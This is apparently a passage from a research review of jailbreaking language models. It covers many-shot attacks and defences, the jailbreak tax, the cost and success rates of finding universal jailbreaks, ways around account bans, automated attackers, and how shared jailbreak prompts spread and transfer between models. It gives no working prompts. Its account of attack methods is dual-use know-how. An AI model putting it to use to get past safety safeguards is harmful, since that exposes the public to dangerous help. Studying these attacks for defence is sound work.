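The left-hand side is the average loss on the harmful answer, and *n* is the number of examples. *C* describes the model's initial resistance, *α* describes how quickly it learns from the examples, and *K* is the floor that the loss approaches as *n* grows. Harmless tasks followed power laws of the same form, which suggests that the jailbreak uses the same ability as the French translations. If so, suppressing one might damage the other.

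The benefit of a defence that raises *C* depends on the exponent *α*, which is higher for models that learn faster from examples. Suppose, for illustration, that *K* is zero and a jailbreak works once the loss falls to 1. The attacker then needs *C*^(1/*α*) examples. With *C* at 4, that is 256 examples if *α* is 0.25 and 16 if *α* is 0.5. If safety training doubles *C*, the requirement rises 16-fold to 4,096 for the slower learner and fourfold to 64 for the faster one.

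Anil and colleagues found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster, and that ordinary safety training, and even training on examples of this attack, raised *C* but left *α* almost unchanged. Anthropic wrote in *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a plainer account of the work, that such training had merely delayed the jailbreak. A delay may be enough if the attacker runs out of context window first. But context windows were growing quickly, and combining this jailbreak with another one reduced the number of examples it needed.

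Changing the prompt before it reached the model worked better. When Anil and colleagues added a written warning before and after the user's text, the attack success rate on one set of requests fell from 61 to 2 per cent. Adding examples of refusals reduced it only to 54 per cent. They had not yet measured the warning's drawbacks for ordinary users.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, were more optimistic about training. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on about 4,000 conversations, including many attacks followed by proper refusals. They also tested removing the markers that separate a user's words from the assistant's, so that an invented conversation looked less like a real one. Each measure slowed the model's learning from harmful examples, and the two worked best together. On three of the four test sets, the fine-tuned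 model didn't become more likely to give the harmful answer as the number of examples grew. It also refused fewer harmless requests than before and could still learn a harmless task from examples.

Ackerman and Panickssery's attacks contained at most 48 examples, because the model's window held only 8,192 tokens. Some of the effect persisted on the remaining test set, and they estimated that the attack would begin to work at roughly 256 examples, which would take up four times the length of the window. The disagreement may come partly from the training data, since Anil and colleagues trained on attacks of up to ten examples and Ackerman and Panickssery on much longer ones. A model with a million-token window would be a harder test.

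*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes a defence that adds one fixed example of safe behaviour to the prompt and requires no training or access to the model's parameters. In its survey of earlier work, the paper warns that defences applied to the prompt may weaken as attacks get longer.

The evidence that size itself increased exposure comes from one family of models that Anthropic trained in 2023, before developers had defences against this attack, so we can infer little from it about how exposed current models are. It better supports the point that an improvement nobody considered risky, in this case a longer context window, can weaken safeguards that had worked until then.

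### Long conversations

An attacker can spread a harmful request over many turns, none of which looks alarming by itself, and each answer the model gives becomes part of the text it continues. In principle, more capable models should be more vulnerable to this, since a model has to keep track of a long conversation to combine the parts of the request.

There is much less evidence about the risk from long conversations than about encodings or examples in the prompt, and Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt left the question open. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested one automated attack that unfolds over several turns and three that use a single prompt. Given the same number of queries, the multi-turn attack did worse overall than two of the single-prompt attacks, though it did better than them on some of the most resistant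 models. Panfilov and colleagues think its earlier reputation owed a lot to the strong model that ran it. They did not test whether larger models were more vulnerable to long conversations in particular.

### What a jailbreak costs the attacker

A jailbreak that gets past a refusal does not always produce a useful answer. A model that has to decode a strange message, play a character and follow a page of odd rules may make mistakes it would not make if asked the question directly. This loss of quality is called the jailbreak tax. If the tax were large for every jailbreak, it would protect the public even when safeguards failed.

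The quality of a jailbroken model's answers is hard to measure, because judging instructions for a weapon takes rare expertise and is itself risky. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 to decline biology or mathematics questions, then used eight jailbreaks to get the answers back. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to appear to be about bombs and other forbidden topics, which triggered the model's own safety training. To make sure that the strange wording hadn't made the problems harder, they kept only those the model could still solve when they were reworded to be about unicorns and magic potions.

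They defined the tax as

$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

and counted only questions that the jailbroken model answered. A model that got 80 per cent right before and 20 per cent afterwards would have paid a tax of 75 per cent.

Jailbreaks that were about equally good at preventing refusals reduced the model's accuracy by very different amounts. Filling the prompt with many examples barely reduced it. Attacks in which a second model kept rewriting the request reduced it far more, by up to 92 per cent on mathematics. Since the best jailbreaks recovered nearly all of the original ability, the refusal training had hidden that ability without removing it.

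In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues examined whether the tax still applied to more capable models. They tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, using five sets of multiple-choice questions in biology and other sciences. Most of the jailbreaks came from outside experts who had attacked Anthropic's safeguards, and 19 of them disguised the text with a cipher. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of phrasing the question and kept the best score, to mimic a determined attacker.

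| Model | Average score without a jailbreak | Average score with one | Mean relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

(The averages, and the losses for the models between the first row and the last, follow from the separate scores that Zhu and colleagues published for each test.)

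The performance lost to jailbreaking shrank steadily as the models improved, from 33.1 to 7.7 per cent. Part of that fall comes from extra thinking, since Opus 4.6 lost 7.7 per cent at its highest thinking setting but 11.4 per cent at its ordinary one. At the highest setting, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better than Sonnet 4.5 and almost as well as Opus 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

Most of the remaining tax at the highest setting came from one test, on planning experiments that copy DNA. The score on that test dropped from 97.0 to 73.2 per cent, while the average loss on the other four was about 3.5 per cent. But 73.2 was still the highest jailbroken score of any model on that test, and the loss was large mainly because the score without a jailbreak had jumped from 75.8 to 97.0. An attacker cares about the quality of the answer, which can improve even while the tax rises.

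The cipher results suggest why stronger models lose less performance when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three of the models and found that success at decoding correlated strongly with success on the questions (0.79). Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Decoding ability therefore affects the risk in two ways, by letting the model understand a disguised request and by leaving it able to answer well. With jailbreaks that don't use ciphers, the losses became small at a much lower level of capability. These jailbreaks lowered Haiku 4.5's score considerably, but generally took less than a tenth off the scores of Sonnet 4 and every stronger model.

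Performance fell more on tasks that required more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8 per cent on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, and 12.0 per cent on a biology test that mostly measures recall. Zhu and colleagues suggest that handling the jailbreak uses up some of the capacity the model needs to answer the question, and that small errors then accumulate across steps. They did not test this explanation, and the trend rests on only five sets of questions.

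If errors do build up, jailbreaks should reduce performance most on long tasks. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training worked as an agent on 30 open-ended biology tasks under each of nine jailbreaks. The average loss was 40 per cent, compared with roughly 8 to 15 per cent for the same model on single questions. The loss ranged from almost nothing to 75.6 per cent. This is the most reassuring result in the study, but the least certain. Agents told to work in cipher kept slipping back into plain English, which a monitor would notice, so the figure reflects a clumsy attack. Better-adapted jailbreaks might reduce performance less, though an agent that stayed in cipher throughout might lose more.

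The 92 per cent in the earlier study is the worst single result, on mathematics, while the 7.7 per cent in the later one is an average across many jailbreaks on science questions, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Nikolić and colleagues also left out refusals, while Zhu and colleagues scored every question, so a refusal would have counted as a wrong answer. The evidence for a falling tax comes from the comparison within the later study, where the jailbreaks and questions stayed the same and only the model changed.

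All of Zhu's co-authors work at Anthropic, and they tested only Anthropic's models. Self-interest doesn't obviously explain the result, since a company has little to gain from announcing that its models remain highly capable when jailbroken, but nobody has yet repeated the work on another company's models. The questions were also harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, and a jailbreak that the classifiers catch gives an attacker nothing, however little it reduces the model's performance. But one, found by automated search, got past them nearly every time and reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2 per cent at its highest thinking setting.

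Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to count on the tax when arguing that a model is safe to release. That advice seems right for question answering. The tax may still be substantial for long autonomous tasks, but a developer would have to measure it for the particular model, jailbreak and task.

### Whether capable models become robust by themselves

A more capable model might be harder to jailbreak because it should be better at working out what a user really wants and at applying the rules it has learned. Some forecasters even expect models that nobody can jailbreak.

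The best evidence in favour comes from Panfilov and colleagues, who had language models try to jailbreak one another. They removed the refusals from 22 open-weight models, used these as attackers, and tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exams. The success rate rose roughly in proportion to the attacker's score, and fell quickly once the target was more capable than the attacker.

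They described the relationship with the formula

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{success rate}) = k\,\big[\operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(t)\big] + b$$

where *a* and *t* are the test scores of the attacker and the target, and logit(*p*) means log(*p*/(1−*p*)), which stretches out differences near 0 and 100 per cent. For a typical target, *k* was 1.73 and *b* was −0.79. To forecast how people would do, Panfilov and colleagues assumed a human attacker with a score of 89.8 per cent. The formula then gives a success rate of about 64 per cent against a target that scores 80, 31 per cent against one that matches the human, and 11 per cent against one that scores 95.

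Those figures depend on treating a person as a language model with a certain exam score. People apply what they learn from one success to the next request, share what they find, and can specialise in jailbreaks without being good at exams. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge most of this. The target models also differed in more than capability, since the more capable ones tended to be newer and their developers had probably put more work into safety. Four early Llama models resisted jailbreaks far better than their scores predicted, apparently because of heavy safety training, which also made Llama 2 models refuse harmless requests. Later Llama models returned to the general trend, so a developer can evidently make a model more robust without making it more capable, and can lose that robustness in the next version.

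Tests by human attackers show a weaker relationship. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) plotted models' GPQA scores against their robustness in a public competition. More capable models were slightly more robust, but capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation (*R*² = 0.097, according to the talk's published summary). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports little or no consistent relationship across individual models in a large public competition, possibly the same one.

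Davies attributed most of the progress to developers' investment in safeguards, such as separate classifiers and training against particular kinds of misuse. He pointed out that AISI needed around five hours to jailbreak one model for the biological requests that its developer had worked hardest to block, but around ten minutes for other harmful requests. Because both results came from the same model, its intelligence does not explain the difference.

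The two sets of results can be reconciled. Panfilov's targets ranged from a model with one billion parameters to OpenAI's o3, and a relationship that is strong across such a range can almost disappear among leading models that all score fairly well. His attackers also relied mainly on persuasion, role play and rewording in ordinary language, which GPT-4 had already resisted better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and did not test the ciphers that only a capable model can read. Greater capability may well make a model harder to persuade while adding to the other ways it can be attacked.

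Giving a model more computation to think before it answers has had similarly mixed results. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a test in which 40 people attacked OpenAI's o1-preview at five levels of thinking without knowing which level they faced. The model was clearly weakest against attack at the lowest level. In the agent competition, however, turning on reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally, and longer reasoning made a negligible difference to o3-mini. Extra thinking probably helps only if the model uses some of it to consider whether it should comply.

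Attackers can use stronger models too. If the gap in capability matters as much as Panfilov and colleagues found, releasing a better open-weight model makes every model already in service easier to jailbreak, without any change to those models. Panfilov and colleagues advise developers to retest their existing safeguards whenever such a model is released.

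## How jailbreaks are found and what finding one costs

People find most jailbreaks by trying inputs and seeing how the model responds. Each attempt takes time and usually costs money, and too many can get an account closed. These limits partly determine who can get past a model's safeguards. In 2026, testers found that the cost of finding a jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between leading models.

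### Who searches

OpenAI said internal and external testers had spent about 5,000 hours red-teaming GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. At least three other groups claimed to have jailbroken the model within a day, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. Two of them reported getting instructions for a Molotov cocktail, a petrol bomb whose design has been public for decades. A day was evidently enough to find some jailbreak, but asking for help with a dangerous virus would have been a much harder test of these jailbreaks.

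Users can collectively spend far more time looking for jailbreaks than any team of testers can. Leading AI systems have 700 million weekly users. If one in 100,000 of them spent an hour a week looking for jailbreaks, that would total 7,000 hours a week.

Specialists make up for their small numbers by knowing what to ask. SecureBio, which found the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra, received the model on 26 October 2026 and delivered its first findings four days later. By 6 November it had received updated versions to test. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI's own testers also found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and the company changed which high-risk requests the models refuse. A developer therefore has to repeat the search for each new version, even if the previous one resisted jailbreaks well.

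Hobbyists add variety to the search for jailbreaks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs public competitions in which anyone can attack anonymised models for prizes. Gray Swan reported that 161 of the thousands of entrants in a 2025 competition, run with AISI, shared a prize pool of $171,800, an average of about $1,070 each. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind funded part of the pool. The entrants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times, according to Gray Swan's *AI Red Teaming*.

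Governments help pay for these competitions and study the results. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that its AI testing centre worked with Gray Swan, AISI and several developers to analyse the data from one competition. Government testers also attack models directly, and can try requests that would be too dangerous to show the public.

Criminals have the strongest motive to look for jailbreaks but the least reason to publish what they find, so most of the evidence about the cost of finding one comes from people who were trying to help.

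### Why repeated attempts pay

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives GPT-6.2 Astra a 2.9 per cent chance of failing on a single attempt by an attacker seeking help with biological weapons. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the attacker has a 51 per cent chance of success within 24 attempts and a 95 per cent chance within 100. An even chance takes 21 attempts for GPT-6.2 Sol, which has a single-attempt failure rate of 3.3 per cent, and 11 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which has a rate of 6.2 per cent.

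If each attempt independently succeeds with a small probability *p*, an attacker needs about 0.69/*p* attempts for an even chance of at least one success. If a developer cuts *p* by a factor of ten, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance. That might discourage someone typing by hand, but a program can send ten times as many messages for a few more dollars.

The 51 per cent is calculated from Gray Swan's figure of 2.9 per cent for a single attempt. The tracker has measured results for repeated attempts at prompt injection, a related attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file so that another person's AI agent will follow them. According to the news site iAfrica, these attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If the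 attempts were independent, those figures would imply success rates of about 0.16 and 17 per cent per attempt. iAfrica also reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, without saying by how much.

An older figure for prompt injection falls between the two. Attackers given ten attempts succeeded about half the time, according to *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), a Help Net Security article on the International AI Safety Report. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, that would imply a success rate of 6.7 per cent per attempt.

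### When the formula misleads

In many searches for jailbreaks, the attempts are not independent, so trying different techniques can help much more than repeating one. Suppose 2.9 per cent of techniques work every time and the rest never do. An attacker who repeats one technique 24 times has a 2.9 per cent chance of success, while one who tries 24 different techniques has about a 51 per cent chance.

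A test by FAR.AI, a research non-profit, suggests that simply repeating a harmful request rarely works. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) put each of 360 harmful requests to four models ten times, without any jailbreak. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 never gave the harmful help. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave it for one request, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 gave it for 15.

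Attackers also differ in skill. In Gray Swan's competition of November 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, of which 157,308 (2.8 per cent) succeeded. (Gray Swan lists 26 tested models beside these totals, but its chart for the competition ranks 24.) If every message had the same independent chance of success, someone who sent 100 would have had a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The average participant sent more than 1,200, yet 74 per cent of participants never succeeded. Many of them may have given up after a few tries. The 1,179 who did succeed averaged 133 successes each, so their searches would look very different from a typical entrant's.

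Attackers' success rates also varied widely between models, from 0.3 per cent of attempts on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Within a conversation, an attacker can learn from a refusal and adjust the next message. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models with single prompts and with longer conversations. Cisco's *proprietary problems* reports that the success rate rose from 2.74 per cent with one prompt to 24.68 per cent over a conversation for GPT-5.4, and from 2.19 to 11.16 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) counts nearly 7,000 attacks in more than 1,400 conversations, or about five per conversation. Five independent attempts at the single-prompt rate would have succeeded 13 per cent of the time against GPT-5.4, about half the observed rate, and 10 per cent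 of the time against Opus 4.5, close to the observed rate.

The assumption that attempts are independent fails in the other direction for Amazon's three Nova models, which resisted attacks better in conversations than in single prompts. If attempts were independent, an attack over a conversation would succeed at least as often as one using a single prompt, because a later failure doesn't undo an earlier success. The two tests may have used requests of different difficulty, or the Nova models may refuse more often once a conversation looks suspicious. A setting can also matter as much as the choice of model. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of attacks over conversations by 44.83 percentage points, from about 88 per cent.

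Bans limit how long the search can go on. Suppose that after each failed attempt the developer closes the account with probability *b*. An attacker who never gives up then succeeds before losing the account with probability

$$P = \frac{p}{p+b-pb}$$

If each attempt has a 2.9 per cent chance of succeeding and each failed attempt has a 10 per cent chance of getting the account banned, an attacker has a 23 per cent chance of succeeding before being banned. Without bans, that chance would approach 100 per cent with enough attempts. If the developer catches half of the failed attempts, it falls to 5.6 per cent. However, someone with three accounts and a 23 per cent chance on each has a 54 per cent chance overall. Bans mean that an attacker needs more accounts as well as more messages, so they are only as effective as the developer's control over who can open an account.

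That control can be weak. Anthropic banned accounts linked to a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*. The users had reached Claude through an intermediary platform that got around regional restrictions. Anthropic and its partners took down the relay networks, but the operator later regained access using new identities. The platform also sent any prompt that Claude rejected to other companies' models with looser safeguards.

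### The price of a universal jailbreak

Switching models this way could save an attacker a lot of money. Timm and colleagues measured how much by attacking the four models with the same set of jailbreaks in July 2026. They started from 67 known techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 could carry a harmful request by themselves, and the rest added to the request, changed its form or followed it up. The 21 optional additions alone give about two million combinations, and the full set gives more than 10⁸ valid ones.

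Timm and colleagues could test only a tiny fraction of these combinations. They drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, with 72 in each area. They first tested each combination on eight requests per area. If it succeeded on at least half, they tested it on 24 more, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they tested it on the full 72. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the requests in at least one area.

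| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert combinations | Average spending per random find | Estimated cost of finding a first one, by area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |

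(The ranges for Grok and Gemini leave out biology, where neither search found a universal jailbreak for any of the four models.)

The expert succeeded with 77 per cent of combinations on Grok 4.5 and 46 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3 and 1.8 per cent for random search. The expert hadn't tailored the combinations to either model. Both searches did best in the same areas on the same models, so the expert seems to have attacked existing weak points more efficiently without finding new kinds of weakness.

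The two cost columns answer different questions. The $58 is the total spent on the random search of Grok 4.5, about $3,700, divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, and many of the 63 may be close copies of each other. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of a first success, roughly as

$$\text{cost} \approx c\,(8+95s)\times m \times r$$

where *c* is the price of one query, *s* is the share of combinations that pass a quick check on eight requests, *m* is the average number of combinations an attacker tries per success, and *r* corrects for near-copies. Confirming that a combination is universal takes 103 queries. If only one combination in ten passes the quick check, the attacker needs an average of 17.5 queries per combination instead of 103. For cyber requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro, skipping the quick check raised the estimate from $581 to about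 $6,200.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes cyber as Grok 4.5's weakest area, at $24 per jailbreak, but the first cyber jailbreak cost an estimated $206 to find, the most of the four areas where the search succeeded. The summary also states that $58 bought an attack that worked in every area, but in the full results no universal jailbreak worked on Grok 4.5 for biology. The press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), combines the random and expert finds and calls all 448 for Grok 4.5 "distinct", though some are near-copies, which is why FAR.AI's own cost formula needs a correction.

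Under every set of assumptions Timm and colleagues tried, Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to jailbreak, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the other two models cost far more. The dollar figures are much less certain than this ranking. They cover the price of queries for someone who already has FAR.AI's software, and leave out labour, lost accounts and the work of building the tools. But an attacker who wants one answer may pay much less than estimated, because they only need a jailbreak that works on a single request.

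A cheap jailbreak is useful only if the jailbroken model can do the task. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct. They cite Zhu and colleagues to argue that the jailbreak tax (the drop in performance a jailbreak causes) disappears as models improve. But Zhu and colleagues found that the tax shrank without disappearing, and that it was still large in a small trial of longer tasks.

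### Why biology held, and what the graders missed

Biology was the only area where all four models withstood both searches. Timm and colleagues first recorded, without using jailbreaks, how often each company's system blocked a harmful request before the model could answer. Every company blocked at least 80 per cent of biology requests. Google blocked 97 to 100 per cent of those sent to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but under 3 per cent in each of the other areas, where the jailbreaks worked. A separate filter probably explains much of the difference, but it can't be the only effective defence, because OpenAI also let most chemical requests through to GPT-5.6 Sol, which still yielded no universal jailbreak.

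The grading may also partly explain the result for biology. Three automatic graders, all based on a small OpenAI model, had to agree before an attempt counted as a success. When people checked 600 responses, the graders had missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes and wrongly passed 2.3 per cent of the failures. With that share of successes missed, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76 per cent, just above the 75 per cent needed to count as universal. In biology the graders missed a third of the successes, so the same jailbreak would score about 67 per cent and not count as universal.

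This arithmetic assumes that the graders miss successes at the same rate for every jailbreak, which cannot be quite right, because ten of the expert's combinations passed the biology test on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the graders have probably missed some jailbreaks that would be useful to an attacker. Grading errors are less likely to explain the zeros for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because people who checked 200 random responses from the two companies' earlier models found no real successes.

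### What zero successes can prove

A search that finds no jailbreaks still puts a limit on how common they can be. If a share *p* of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random draws would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is 0.3 per cent. Timm and colleagues can therefore be 95 per cent confident that at most about three combinations in a thousand were universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

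But 0.3 per cent of 10⁸ combinations is 300,000, so the test is consistent with there being no jailbreaks among them or a great many that are hard to find by chance. The $14,200 figure comes from the same limit. It is a lower bound on the expected cost of a random search, though a lucky attacker could spend less.

The expert's 500 failures can't be used in this calculation because the expert chose the combinations deliberately, but they may be the more persuasive evidence. Combinations from the same set worked about half the time or better on the two weaker models, so their complete failure on the other two points to a real difference in safeguards.

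Both results apply only to the techniques tested. Timm and colleagues sent fixed messages and did not test agents. Most importantly, they left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to what the target model does, because running them for every request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The test therefore leaves the most uncertainty about the two models with no recorded failures.

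Many safety tests share this weakness. The talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* warns that tests with fixed requests and attacks that don't adapt give a false sense of security. The speaker helps run Gray Swan's competitions, an alternative to such tests, but the criticism is sound. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that checks whether refusals hold under common techniques, and leaves more sophisticated ones to later versions. The index also tests whether models answer harmless requests, so a model cannot get a top score by refusing everything.

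FAR.AI treats its own test as a minimum standard, because a model that passes may still be vulnerable to other attacks. A model that fails is vulnerable to attacks that other companies already block. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report how easily people can bypass their safeguards for each way they offer a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

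### Programs and models that attack

Adaptive search used to need a patient person, but a program can now repeatedly alter an input and keep whichever version gets closest to success. Even a well-defended developer can be seriously affected. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a jailbreak found this way nearly always beat Anthropic's classifiers.

A language model can also act as the attacker, reading each refusal and rewriting the request in ordinary language, as in the experiments by Panfilov and colleagues. This weakens the independence assumption further, because a good attacker bases each attempt on the ones before it. It also lets someone with no skill at jailbreaking search for jailbreaks by running a capable open-weight model, paying only for computing time.

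FAR.AI's test relied on AI models for much of its preparation. A jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, drafted most of the harmful requests and the answers used to build the marking schemes. Open-weight models then rated the technical requests, because proprietary models often refused. An attacker could use open-weight models in the same way, so strong safeguards on closed models don't prevent people from using AI to search for ways around those safeguards.

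Automated search usually needs many queries to the target, most of which fail, and this gives the developer a pattern to detect. If each failed query carries even a small risk of a ban, a method that fails thousands of times will use up many accounts. Attackers can avoid this by searching on an open-weight model and hoping that the result also works on the closed one, but they then lose the feedback from the target that makes adaptive search effective.

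### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

Developers face the repeated-attempts problem on a larger scale when they release a model. A failure that occurs once in a million requests will probably not appear in a test of 10,000, but it will occur about a thousand times in a billion requests. If the test finds no failures, developers can conclude from the rule of three only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000.

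Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, got more information from the same number of tests by measuring how close each request came to causing a failure. A request that produces a safe answer may still have had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous one. A developer can calculate the chance of a specific dangerous answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens, without waiting for the answer to appear.

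They then looked at the worst request in each sample and found that its chance of causing a failure rose predictably as the sample grew. The relationship is roughly

$$-\log p_{\max}(n) \approx A\,n^{-k}$$

where *p*ₘₐₓ is the highest chance of failure among *n* requests, and *A* and *k* are constants fitted to the test results. Suppose the worst of 1,000 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, and the worst of 10,000 has a chance of one in 32,000. The formula then predicts about one in 2,400 for the worst of 100,000 requests, and one in 340 for the worst of a million. A developer could see the danger coming even if no test had produced a single harmful answer.

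Jones and colleagues found that forecasts of this kind held for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested, for behaviour that included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. The method assumes that requests after release resemble those in the test. That is reasonable for ordinary users and for attackers who keep using the same techniques. The assumption fails when someone invents a new technique, because the test included no requests that use it.

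## How jailbreaks spread, and how fast developers close them

Finding a jailbreak can take an expert hours, but once somebody posts a prompt that works, anyone can copy it in seconds and use it until the developer blocks it. In 2023, people copied jailbreaks much faster than developers closed them. By late 2025, known jailbreaks no longer worked for the most dangerous requests on the best-defended models, although experts could still find new ones.

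### Prompts shared online in 2023

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, posted by 803 user accounts. Most accounts seem to have belonged to amateurs, since 79 per cent shared only one jailbreak. But 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days, and the most active posted 36 over 250 days.

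The researchers then identified 131 groups of prompts with similar wording, which they call "communities". About nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in each of these small groups, over 42 days. For the larger groups, the averages were 24 accounts and 208 days. So most jailbreaks hardly spread, while a few spread widely and lasted for months, possibly because users pass on and adapt the ones that work.

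Families of jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. One took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, apparently because its users had asked each other not to post it publicly. Secrecy slows a jailbreak's spread but also makes it harder for the developer to discover.

Five of the jailbreak prompts got forbidden answers more than 95 per cent of the time from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. A prompt can stay online long after it stops working, so Shen and colleagues also tested prompts from the 11 largest families on three successive versions of GPT-3.5.

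| Version of GPT-3.5 | Success without a jailbreak | Average success with one | Success of the best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

(Success without a jailbreak is high because the questions covered subjects such as legal advice and political lobbying, which the model often discussed anyway.)

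Several of the largest families had been online since January or February, yet the June version was almost as vulnerable as the March one. These families were public for more than eight months before OpenAI released the November version, which resisted most of their prompts. By comparison, a typical family took about three weeks to reach a new kind of site. OpenAI may have protected its own chat product sooner than the versions in the table, which it offered to programmers. The figures also come from a time when jailbreaking was new and developers had little practice at responding.

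### From one model to another

A jailbreak spreads further if it also works on models it wasn't written for. About 90 per cent of the jailbreaks on the website FlowGPT were aimed at GPT-3.5, but Shen and colleagues also tried prompts from the largest families on five other models. The effect was clearest for questions about illegal activity, which most of the models usually refused.

| Model | Success without a jailbreak | Average success with one | Success of the best prompt |
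|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.3% | 51.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 1.3% | 54.4% | 100% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 12.7% | 49.3% | 85.3% |
| ChatGLM (ZhipuAI) | 11.3% | 46.8% | 96.7% |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 6.7% | 52.6% | 90.0% |
| Dolly (Databricks) | 77.3% | 77.2% | 89.3% |

On average, the jailbreaks worked about as well on PaLM 2, ChatGLM and Vicuna as on GPT-3.5. They made no difference on Dolly because it had so little safety training. Transfer looks weaker in the averages across all subjects, which include ones such as legal advice. On PaLM 2, for example, that average rose only from 52.8 to 55.5 per cent, because the model already answered many of the questions without a jailbreak.

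Jailbreaks can transfer from one model to another because developers train their models in similar ways. A prompt that exploits the conflict between a model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse harmful requests may work on any model that has had both. Safeguards outside the model vary more between developers. A company may screen requests with its own classifier, which may block a prompt that would have worked on the model.

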